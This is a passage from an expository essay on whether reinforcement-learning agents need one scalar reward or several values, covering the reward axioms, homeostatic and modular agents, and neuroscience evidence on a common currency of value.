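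A strict order of priority fails too, for example "be as safe as possible, and use food only to break ties". This rule satisfies independence but breaks continuity, because no amount of food makes up for any loss of safety. In practice, putting a very large weight on safety can often give the same ranking. Suppose the robot is choosing from a list of plans whose safety scores are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and no plan brings more than 10 units of food. A weight above 10,000 on safety then ranks the plans just as the strict rule would.

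Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem about groups of people by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the members are drives instead of people, the theorem describes the summing robot.

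These results depend on a strict standard, since the reward has to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem is almost trivial. As long as the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time, a designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Some scalar reward therefore makes the modular robot's rule optimal, although that rule never adds its drives up. (The foraging animal's best plan is a mixture, so a reward can make it optimal only by making always being bold optimal too.)

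Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated world. The reward therefore needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too. A reward for copying a known policy is also of little use to a designer who doesn't yet know what the robot should do.

### When one choice depends on another

Some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward even though they involve only one value. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

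Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If always going right and always going up are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every square. An agent that goes right in some squares and up in others therefore earns as much reward as one that always moves in the same direction.

A second example has a short proof. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each one it presses a red or a green button. The designer wants it to press different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Let $x$ be the total value of its presses in the first room and $y$ the total in the second. Then

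$$(x_{\text{red}} + y_{\text{green}}) + (x_{\text{green}} + y_{\text{red}}) = (x_{\text{red}} + y_{\text{red}}) + (x_{\text{green}} + y_{\text{green}})$$

The two acceptable policies are on the left, and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. If both acceptable policies earn the most reward possible, both unacceptable ones must too. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal indifference, because which button is better in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first.

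A reward with two numbers can separate these policies. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each press of one button, say green, a reward of 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and requires totals of at least 2 and at least −8, so the discounted number of green presses must be between 2 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that always presses green scores 10, one that never does scores 0, and one that presses green in only one room scores about 5. Miura proves that limits of this kind can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The reward constructed in the proof may need as many numbers as there are unacceptable policies, and there could be a great many of those.

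That condition excludes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in what they would do there. The example violates one of the theorem's assumptions rather than an axiom, because Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they lead to. The loss seems minor. A designer may well care how a robot would behave in a fire, but if there is any chance of a fire, policies that respond to it differently lead to different histories, so a reward can distinguish them.

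Such failures are common, at least in very small worlds. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for worlds with four situations and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, they found sets that no reward could express, and the proportion of such sets grew when the policies in a set differed more from one another.

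Skalse and Abate add tasks that depend on what the agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to where you started". A designer who knew a robot's building could penalise the robot for entering places with no way back, but no single list of such places works in every building. Empowerment, the drive to have many possible outcomes within reach, is a goal of the same type. An agent that seeks it does receive one number per step, but it has to calculate that number from a model of the world it is in. Bowling and colleagues' framework leaves such goals out because it compares only what actually happens.

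### Adding memory

In several of these cases, giving the agent a memory is enough to solve the problem. If the agent on the grid remembers its first move, the designer can penalise any later move in a different direction. If the robot with the buttons remembers the last colour it pressed, it can earn 1 for pressing the other colour. The reward is still a single number, and it is Markov again because the memory is part of the agent's situation.

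Memory also helps with caution. Skalse and Abate describe an agent offered a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. An ordinary agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A cautious agent might instead care about the square root of its total reward. If it starts with nothing, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66, so it takes the 5. If it already has 100, the certain option is worth about 10.25 and the gamble about 10.27, so it gambles.

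A cautious agent might maximize the expected square root of its total earnings. Its choice then depends on how much it has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce this kind of caution over every conceivable history. But if the agent keeps a running total in memory, the designer can reward each increase in the total's square root.

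Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found a problem that affects even a plain sum. An agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent hardly cares about playing later. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these totals:

| Plan | Value today |
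|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. This repeats forever, so the agent ends up playing every day, which is the plan it ranked lowest.

Neither value is irrational by itself, but the fifth axiom allows only one discount for each experience, and these two values need different ones. The summing robot avoids procrastinating because it discounts its total by a single factor, but this means it must discount hunger, thirst and curiosity at the same rate.

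In Pitis's remedy, the agent stores just one extra number for each value, a weight that it multiplies by that value's own discount factor every day. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, and it keeps working after that.

This makes the agent consistent by having its preferences on the first day determine all its later choices. Pitis doesn't think an agent should always be bound this way, since preferences change, and proposes a compromise in which old preferences gradually lose influence.

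A reward that depends on memory can also make the foraging animal behave well. If the animal earns 1 for doing the opposite of what it did last time, it will alternate between being bold and being careful, and its average safety will be 0. But the designer has to work out the right behavior first and then reward it. If being bold became more dangerous, with a safety score of −3, the animal should be bold only a quarter of the time. The designer would then have to write a new reward, although the original goal, with its limit on average safety, would still be correct.

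This reward also doesn't rank the animal's other plans the way the original goal does, and no amount of memory would change that. The first four axioms already apply to whole histories, so a goal that violates them will still violate them however much of the history the animal remembers.

### Is it a fault to break an axiom?

Defenders of the axioms can accept all these examples and answer that the goals are faulty. Bowling and colleagues make this case against constraints using sequential consistency, their name for the principle that what an agent should do after something has happened shouldn't depend on what might have happened instead.

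The foraging animal breaks this principle. Before the coin toss, its best plan was to be bold on tails, because the chance of heads kept its average safety at 0. Once the coin has landed on tails, being bold has an average safety of −1 and breaks the limit. If the animal sticks to its plan, it takes a risk it would otherwise refuse, only because the coin could have landed on heads. This is a good objection, since the possibility of heads doesn't make a hawk any less dangerous. It is less convincing for a company that must limit accidents across a fleet of taxis, because the company is averaging over taxis that are all actually on the road.

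Completeness is easier to doubt. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that are hard to compare, such as justice and mercy. Suppose a judge finds neither a just sentence nor a merciful one better. If she considered them equally good, a slight improvement to the merciful sentence should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she doesn't consider them equal, and no pair of numbers can represent her view. She still has to pass a sentence, but choosing one doesn't show that she ranks it higher.

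Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate both the completeness and independence axioms. They don't dispute the theorem, but say its axioms come from economics and fit organisms badly.

Hamidi and Deacon argue against completeness on the grounds that an organism's final aim is to persist and reproduce, and that the countless ways of doing this that have evolved aren't ranked. Grass, for example, isn't better or worse than a grasshopper. This is true, but completeness concerns the choices of a single agent, and no organism has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. Hamidi and Deacon also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't. But a threshold gives a complete ranking with two levels, which a scalar reward can represent as 1 for being alive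 and 0 for being dead. Completeness would fail only if the ways of surviving were incomparable for the organism itself, and Hamidi and Deacon don't show that they are.

They argue against independence by noting that too little water or too much heat is fatal. They conclude that a drive is a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximise, as in "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". A risk budget does break independence, for the same reason that the foraging animal's limit does. But a lethal limit applies to the water in an animal's body, not to an average over possible outcomes, so a scalar reward can handle it with a large penalty for dehydration. The argument therefore works only if animals budget their risks, and lethal limits don't establish that they do.

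### Committees with vetoes

An agent can have incomplete preferences without being easy to exploit, as the AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out in his essay *Why Subagents?*. Someone might refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and also refuse the reverse. No utility function over toppings describes these preferences, yet nobody can make money by leading this person through a cycle of trades. Wentworth argued that such an agent works like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. He thought financial markets worked the same way, and that committees might be a better model of agents than single maximisers.

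Four years later, after a colleague had changed his mind, Wentworth argued the opposite in *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay written with a co-author. The essay imagines two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both agree:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they keep mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

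So they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John loses 1 when they move from mushroom to anchovy but gains 2 when they move from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 2 from the first swap and loses 1 from the second. If both swaps happen equally often, each comes out ahead by 1. If one swap would happen more often than the other, they can waive each veto at random, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, but more pepperoni and less mushroom. They now rank the toppings completely, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Wentworth's essay concludes that any such committee has a reason to become a single utility maximiser.

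If this is right, a robot whose hunger and curiosity each had a veto would do better to become something like the summing robot. The argument doesn't apply to the modular robot with its rule about dangerously low needs, because that rule involves no vetoes. But the essay lists several weaknesses in the argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, yet ignore the future whenever they consider a swap. They might also disagree about which swaps people are likely to offer, and then there may be no contract that appeals to both.

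Critics have objected that incomplete preferences needn't come from a committee. An agent might have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or the time to work out an answer, in which case there are no subagents to make a contract with each other. An agent could also compare whole plans in advance and pick one that no other available plan beats. It would then avoid ending up with mushroom without having to decide how anchovy compares with pepperoni.

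The dispute matters in AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Even if every sensible committee becomes a single maximiser, it still has more than one drive, since John and David still like different pizzas and the contract works only because it serves both.

### Curiosity and the axioms

A curious robot can satisfy all five axioms, although at first it seems to break the last one. In the room with three loudspeakers, the robot that seeks learning progress got less and less reward from the code. If its situation is described only as "next to the second loudspeaker", the same experience has a different value each time, so the reward isn't Markov. Pitis notes that many popular exploration methods have this feature. Memory solves the problem here too, because once the robot's situation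 includes what it already knows, its current situation and action determine how much it can expect to learn.

If outcomes include what the robot knows, a robot that maximises expected learning can compare any two plans, never prefers them in a circle and doesn't change its preferences because of irrelevant coin tosses. It also satisfies continuity, because it will accept some small risk of any danger if there is enough to learn. The robot that judged it worth looking down a stairwell despite a 10% chance of a fatal fall was therefore consistent.

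Worse agents satisfy the five axioms even more easily. A robot that received a reward of 3 for every step it spent beside the noisy loudspeaker, and nothing for anything else, would satisfy them all without any memory. A robot that refused to put people at any extra risk, however much it could learn by doing so, would violate the continuity axiom.

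## What does an agent gain by keeping several values separate?

So far, the summing robot has given each of its drives a fixed weight. But the importance of a bodily need varies, since a meal is worth a great deal to a starving animal and nothing to a full one. A designer can build this variation into a single reward, which removes some of the reasons for wanting separate values.

### Needs that can be satisfied

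*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, by the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, measures how far an agent's needs are from their set-points. If $h_i$ is the current level of need $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set-point and $H$ is the list of all the levels, the total drive is

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are constants. The reward at each step is the amount by which the total drive falls:

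$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that is 4 units short of food and lacks nothing else has a drive of $\sqrt{4^4} = 16$. A meal of 2 units lowers the drive to $\sqrt{2^4} = 4$, for a reward of 12. A second meal of the same size gives a reward of only 4, and a third would overshoot the set-point and give a reward of $-4$.

If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the first meal lowers its drive from $\sqrt{4^4 + 3^4} \approx 18.4$ to $\sqrt{2^4 + 3^4} \approx 9.8$, so the reward is about 8.5 instead of 12. A second meal would give a reward of only about 0.8, while 2 units of water would give about 5.7, so the animal should now drink. The reward is still a single number, but it depends on all of the animal's needs.

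Because $n$ is larger than $m$, food is worth more to a hungrier animal. If both were 2, the two meals would be worth the same to an animal that was only hungry. Because $m$ is larger than 1, each need reduces the value of satisfying the others. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for both effects. Rats work harder for food after going without it, and animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus. The formula also makes an agent averse to risk. Our hungry animal would prefer a certain 2 units of food, worth 12, to an even chance of 4 units or nothing, worth 8 on average.

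Using this formula for bodily needs largely fixes the summing robot, which passed up the tap for a room worth 4. If the robot were 4 units short of water, drinking 2 units would be worth 12, so it would drink. Once it was only 1 unit short, topping up would be worth 1, so it would explore. However, it could still leave the tap for a room worth 13.

Homeostatic reward resembles learning progress in one respect, which is that the intermediate values cancel. Without discounting, an animal that starves for a week and then eats its fill earns as much as one that eats straight away. With a discount factor below 1, the return works out as

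$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

as long as the drive stays within some limit. The animal can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so the only way to increase the return is to keep its future drives low, and sooner rather than later. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence between seeking reward and staying healthy, and they suggest it as a reason why animals discount the future at all.

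The return can never exceed the starting drive. But unlike the curious robot, an animal never runs out of reasons to act, because its body keeps using up food and water.

The same reward can teach an agent to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received the same signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from the set-point.

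A set-point, the internal state an agent tries to maintain, can also keep the agent away from some dangers it has never experienced. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set-point, knew nothing, and could move its internal state one unit per step in either direction. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set-point. Each step away brought a penalty, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached an extreme. This works for cold or thirst, which gradually worsen, but not for a fall down a stairwell.

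### One learner or four?

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent with several needs learns better if it keeps them separate. They built a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent could see the squares around it and sense its four internal levels. Each level had a set-point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step unless the agent stood where it could replenish that level. The resources never ran out, and the agent had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

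The monolithic agent had one neural network, whose reward was the fall in total drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each of which received a reward for a single need. It added up the four networks' values for each possible move and chose the move with the highest total. Unlike the robot with the emergency rule, this agent did add up its needs, but it added learned values instead of rewards. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and every network received the same information.

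The researchers measured how far the four levels were from their set-points, on average, in the second half of each agent's life. They also varied how much the agents explored. Reinforcement-learning agents often choose actions at random at first, then do so less and less. In this study, the random phase lasted from 1 to 10,000 steps, after which 1% of actions were still random.

The monolithic agent did better the longer the random phase lasted. Even with a random phase of only one step, the modular agent did as well as or better than the best monolithic agents.

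Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore because they value different actions. When the agent is short of food, the food module's values are the largest, so the agent goes to the food corner. The food module is using what it already knows, while the other three learn about squares that their own values would never have led the agent to visit. As the agent fills up, food loses its value and another module takes control, while the rest explore.

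Earlier, we asked whether curiosity could supply an agent's other motives. In this experiment, an agent with no curiosity still did some of the exploring that curiosity would produce, because it had four bodily needs. But the exploration was only a side effect of those needs, so an agent that had found reliable sources of all four resources would have no reason to look anywhere else.

In a second test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through each agent's lifetime, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the monolithic agent's levels drifted and did not clearly recover.

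This looks like strong evidence for modularity, but the formula for the drive may explain much of it. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set-point. If it still counts towards the total drive, as the formula implies, then making up a shortage of 2 units in another need earns the monolithic agent

$$\sqrt{15^4 + 2^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.04$$

where it would have earned 4 if the other needs had been satisfied. The monolithic agent had almost no reward left to work for. Each module calculated its own drive separately, so its reward stayed at 4. A designer could give a monolithic agent the same protection by setting $m = 1$, which stops one need from reducing the value of the others. A comparison with that reward would show how much of the difference comes from having four learners.

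The modular agent's advantage in exploration also depends on the agent it was compared with. The monolithic agent explored only by acting at random, which is about the crudest method. A monolithic agent with a novelty bonus might well have explored just as well.

The same team tested the two designs in a wider variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular agents again explored without being made to, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their needs balanced better as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed the last two advantages partly to the exploration and partly to more efficient representation. A module that handles water can ignore most of what matters only for food, while a single network has to learn how every combination of needs bears on every action. The more efficient representation seems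 to be the more important finding, because a designer can fix a lack of exploration in other ways, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of needs.

### Changing the goal later

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, makes a more general case for vector rewards. One of its arguments is that an agent with separate values can adjust when its priorities change.

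A self-driving taxi, for example, might learn two routes. The fast one scores 8 for punctuality and 3 for saving energy, and the slow one scores 5 and 7. If energy has a weight of 0.5, the fast route is worth 9.5 and the slow one 8.5. Now the company raises the weight to 1. A taxi that has stored the scores separately can calculate that the fast route is worth 11 and the slow one 12, and it changes route at once. A taxi that has stored only the totals has to learn its values again, because it can't tell how much of each total was for energy.

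Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that act on their current goal while also learning what would be best under others. This is useful for a machine that has to work for years. But the taxi can only switch to a route it has learned about. If the new weights favour a third route that it never considered, having separate scores for the first two doesn't help. To prepare for every possible set of weights, the taxi has to learn a collection of policies, which may be large. And if passengers start to care about noise, which wasn't one of the original values, the designer has to change the system.

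Separate values also allow rules that aren't weighted sums, such as maximising whichever score is lower. Suppose the taxi has three routes, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. This rule selects the third route, which no weighted sum would select. If the two weights add up to 1, the third route is always worth 4, and at least one of the other two is always worth 5 or more.

The engineers who build a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be the ones who answer for its accidents. Vamplew and colleagues therefore want other people to be able to see and revise the car's trade-offs. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of good policies, an overseer helps choose one, and the overseer later reviews the results.

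They also give the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. A system with separate values could detect that it was uncertain about this trade-off, then ask a human or shut down safely. If the parrot flew straight at the production line, the system would have to act at once and report its choice for review.

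Some of this is possible with one reward too, since a designer can record how much of the summing robot's reward came from each drive without changing how the robot learns. But that record covers only what happened. Separate values also show what the agent expected from the options it rejected, which an investigator would want to know after an accident. Vamplew and colleagues admit that none of this guarantees control over a machine much more intelligent than its overseers.

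They go too far in concluding that a single reward couldn't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. Pitis's remedy for the agent that kept putting off work shows that it can, provided the agent remembers a weight for each value. A modular agent can more simply give each need its own discount factor, but it then risks procrastinating in the same way.

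The disagreement with Silver and colleagues is also narrower than the title suggests. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge and for learning by imitation. They also accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, just as evolution, which selects only for reproductive success, produced animals with many needs. They reply that designers who can provide separate rewards directly shouldn't wait for an agent to invent them. That is sensible engineering advice, but in giving it they concede that an agent could start with one reward.

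### Curiosity as a separate value

When an engineer adds a curiosity bonus to a task reward, the bonus affects everything the agent learns. A corridor that once earned a large bonus keeps some of its high value after the bonus has faded, and the agent may wander back and forth between places it already knows.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, keep the two apart. Their agent learns a value $Q$ from the task reward and a second value $U$ from the exploration reward, and combines them only when it acts:

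$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a)\right]$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how curious the agent is. Suppose that turning right, towards a charger, has a task value of 2 and an exploration value of 0, while turning left, towards an unexplored room, has a task value of 1 and an exploration value of 3. With $\kappa = 1$, left is worth 4 and right is worth 2, so the robot explores. If its owner sets $\kappa$ to 0, the robot turns right at the next step. Ignoring the task value $Q$ instead makes the same robot purely curious.

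Morere and Ramos compared this agent with one that used the same bonus in the ordinary way. One test was a grid with a cliff. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off the cliff, which also sent it back to the start. After 30 attempts, the researchers switched off both exploration and learning. The agent with separate values continued to perform well, but the other agent's performance collapsed because its learned values still contained the old bonuses. It couldn't correct them with learning switched off, so the test shows how much the bonuses had distorted its values, but not how long it would have taken to recover.

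In a second test, a taxi had to collect a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and deliver them to the right place. The agent scored 1 for a delivery and lost 0.1 each time it tried to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The researchers stopped exploration once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test runs in a row. Both kinds of agent reached this target nine times out of ten, but the one with separate values needed 111 attempts on average and the other needed 242. Once exploration had stopped, the agent with separate values averaged 0.08, though with a wide spread, and the other averaged −33, equivalent to about 330 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs and no deliveries.

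Keeping the values separate also made the agent less sensitive to the scale of its rewards. When the researchers multiplied the task rewards by 100 and adjusted the weight on exploration to match, only the agent that added an exploration bonus to the task reward got worse, because it had to fit two quantities of very different sizes into one estimate.

These are small worlds, and the advantage is greatest when somebody wants to turn curiosity down partway through, as engineers often do. An animal might want to as well, since a rat that smells a cat should stop exploring without forgetting what made the rest of the room interesting.

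### The costs of separate values

Adding up the modules' values can lead to an action that none of them wants. Imagine that the modular robot is short of both charge and water and stands between two doors. One leads to a charger and the other to a tap, and going through either locks the other for good. Each module gives its own door a value of 10. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each module learns as though it alone will choose every later action, the values are:

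| Action | Hunger module | Thirst module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the tap | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Each module gives its own door a slightly higher value than waiting, because it assumes that its preferred action will be taken at the next step. The robot therefore waits. The table is the same at the next step, so the robot waits again, and this continues until its battery dies. A monolithic robot would take into account that it could have only one of the two, value waiting at 9, and go through a door.

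Dulberg and colleagues don't report anything like this, and nothing in their grid locked behind the agent. There is also a remedy, which is to have each module learn from what the robot actually does. Both modules then discover that waiting brings them nothing. But if every module's value describes the same behaviour and uses the same discount factor, the total of the values is exactly the value of the total reward:

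$$Q_1^\pi(s,a) + Q_2^\pi(s,a) = Q_{1+2}^\pi(s,a)$$

A robot that adds up its separate values and picks the action with the highest total has the same goal as a robot that keeps only the sum. Keeping the values separate can still help it learn faster or adapt to new weights. To have a different goal, it would need to combine the values in some way other than adding them.

Someone has to choose that rule, and every option fails in some cases. Giving full control to the most urgent need would get the robot through one of the doors. But it would also make a hungry robot choose a route to the charger worth 10 over a route worth 9.9 that also passes a tap.

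Dulberg and colleagues suggest that another learning agent could decide how much weight each module gets. This agent would need its own reward. If that reward were the fall in total drive, the system would again be optimizing a single number, only one level up.

Vector rewards also complicate interactions between agents. A game with finitely many strategies always has a Nash equilibrium if each player's result is a single number. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which may be randomised. Vamplew and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium is not guaranteed when each player's result is a list of numbers.

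Needs that affect one another are a further difficulty. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and the body lets its temperature rise above the set-point because this helps it recover. An agent that minimises total drive over a long period can learn to accept the fever. A module concerned only with temperature would favour cooling down at every step, and the agent's recovery would depend on how strongly the other modules outweighed it. In the 2022 experiment each resource affected only one need, so it didn't test how a modular agent would handle needs that interact.

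A monolithic agent that can sense its needs may do just as well in many cases. One network that receives both the camera image and the battery level can learn to value the charger when the battery is low and the unexplored room when it isn't. The monolithic agent in the 2022 experiment did this with four needs, and it fell only slightly short of whatever set-points the researchers gave it. It learned more slowly and coped badly with the fixed level, but neither problem shows that it was unable to represent several needs.

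Yoshida and colleagues still define reward as the fall in one combined drive, and mention the modular design as a promising extension. They report that agents of this general kind now learn from camera images, control simulated bodies that move continuously, and work in at least one real-world system. Some learn whole-body movement purely as a side effect of having to fetch what they need. Exploration remains awkward, because an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while searching for food. Yoshida and colleagues recommend adding intrinsic rewards such as curiosity to help with the search.

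## Do brains and feelings use one scale of value or several?

An engineer can choose whether a robot adds up its drives, but neuroscientists have to work out whether animal brains evolved to do so. Some of their evidence comes from watching animals choose between very different things, such as juice and information. Even if a brain compares everything on one scale, feelings might not all fall on a single scale.

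### The case for a common currency

A thirsty deer can't drink at a pool and hide in the trees at the same time, so its brain has to choose between them. Many neuroscientists think brains do this by giving every option a value on a single scale, which they call a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines it as one continuous dimension for how good or bad each option is overall. The dimension has to represent amounts, so a ranking of the options wouldn't count.

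The need to choose doesn't prove that brains have a single scale of value. The modular robot with its rule about dangerously low needs also does one thing at a time, without calculating how many discoveries a drink is worth. Sripada argues on theoretical grounds that a common currency is efficient. An animal that deals in ten kinds of goods would need 45 exchange rates to cover every pair, but only ten values if it rated each good on a common scale. If one food stopped being nourishing, an animal using exchange rates would have to correct nine of them, while an animal using a common scale would have to correct one value. This is a good reason for an animal that makes fine trade-offs to have a common currency, but we still need evidence that animals make such trade-offs.

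Some of that evidence comes from brain imaging. Sripada reports that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the value people expect from a good. Both regions respond to food, money, attractive faces, social gains and even moral outcomes, and their activity predicts what people choose. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the idea of a common currency, describes an experiment in which activity in part of the prefrontal region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces.

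Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested whether the value signal depends on whether people see or hear an option. People chose between a safe option and a lottery, which was presented either visually or aloud. Activity in the front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the lottery's value in both cases. A program trained to decode value from brain activity in the visual trials also worked on the auditory trials, and vice versa. But visual areas also responded to value in the visual trials, and auditory areas did in the auditory trials, so the same brains had both a general value signal and specialised ones.

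### Can an agent choose without values?

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, whose criticisms Sripada discusses, point to learning methods that seem to do without a currency. In a policy gradient method, the agent stores a weight for each action, which determines how likely it is to take that action. A simple version raises the weight $\theta_a$ of the action it has just taken by

$$\Delta\theta_a = \eta\, R\,\bigl(1 - \pi(a)\bigr)$$

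where $R$ is the reward that followed, $\pi(a)$ was the probability of the action and $\eta$ is a small step size. The other weights fall to compensate.

At the summing robot's junction, the unexplored room is worth 4 and the tap 3. If the robot starts out equally likely to choose either and $\eta$ is 0.1, a visit to the room raises the room's weight by 0.2, and a visit to the tap raises the tap's by 0.15. After many visits, the robot nearly always chooses the room. It would end up doing the same if the rewards were 40 and 30, so nobody could infer the room's value from its final behaviour. Hayden and Niv conclude that such an agent acts without calculating what its options are worth.

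Sripada replies that the currency is in $R$. The robot could learn to prefer the room only because learning and drinking earned rewards in the same units. It compared these rewards while it was learning, so its habits already reflect the comparison by the time it acts. This answers the objection for any agent that learns from one reward, but it doesn't show that brains learn this way. An agent could instead learn about each need separately and compare them only when it has to act.

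Another problem for the theory is that people's preferences change with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation, which shouldn't happen if their choices follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Sripada answers that a brain can use a scale without obeying those axioms. Suppose a robot values the tap at 3 and an unexplored room at 4 when the other doors are shut, but values that room at only 2 when a more exciting room is open next door. Its preference between the tap and the first room would depend on a third room it might not be able to enter, but it would still compare everything on one scale each time it chose.

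That defence makes the theory harder to test. If the values people assign can change from one choice to the next, a wide range of behaviour will fit some set of values. Sripada accepts that the theory would be false wherever strong evidence showed that people choose by fixed rules or rankings instead.

### What will an animal give up for information?

If curiosity uses the same currency as hunger and thirst, animals should be willing to trade information against other goods. The neuroscientists Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran the best-known experiments on this, with macaque monkeys. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes the design. A monkey was going to receive either a large or a small reward, and nothing it did could change which. It could choose among three targets, which differed only in what the monkey would see while it waited:

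- The first target always led to a cue that revealed the size of the reward.
- The second led to such a cue half the time, and otherwise to one that revealed nothing.
- The third always led to a cue that revealed nothing.

The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and preferred the second to the third. The researchers recorded from neurons in the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain. These neurons responded differently to the same informative cue depending on which target the monkey had chosen.

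If the two rewards are equally likely, an informative cue provides 1 bit of information. After the first target, the monkey expects 1 bit and gets it. After the second, it expects half a bit on average, so an informative cue provides half a bit more than expected and an empty cue half a bit less. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka called these differences information prediction errors. The neurons signalled them along with ordinary errors about reward, which suggests that the brain values information and juice on the same scale.

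Later work suggests the same conclusion. *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, reports that the dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of information. Monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain, and they prefer to get it earlier.

But perhaps the monkeys don't value information at all. Iigaya and colleagues propose that an animal enjoys anticipating a reward, and that the surprise of good news makes this anticipation more intense. A monkey that learns early about a large reward then has longer to look forward to it. If so, the monkey values only the reward, and enjoys it both while waiting and on receiving it. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* measured electrical activity at people's scalps and found signals that fitted both explanations, because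 the cards that should increase anticipation also gave more information than expected.

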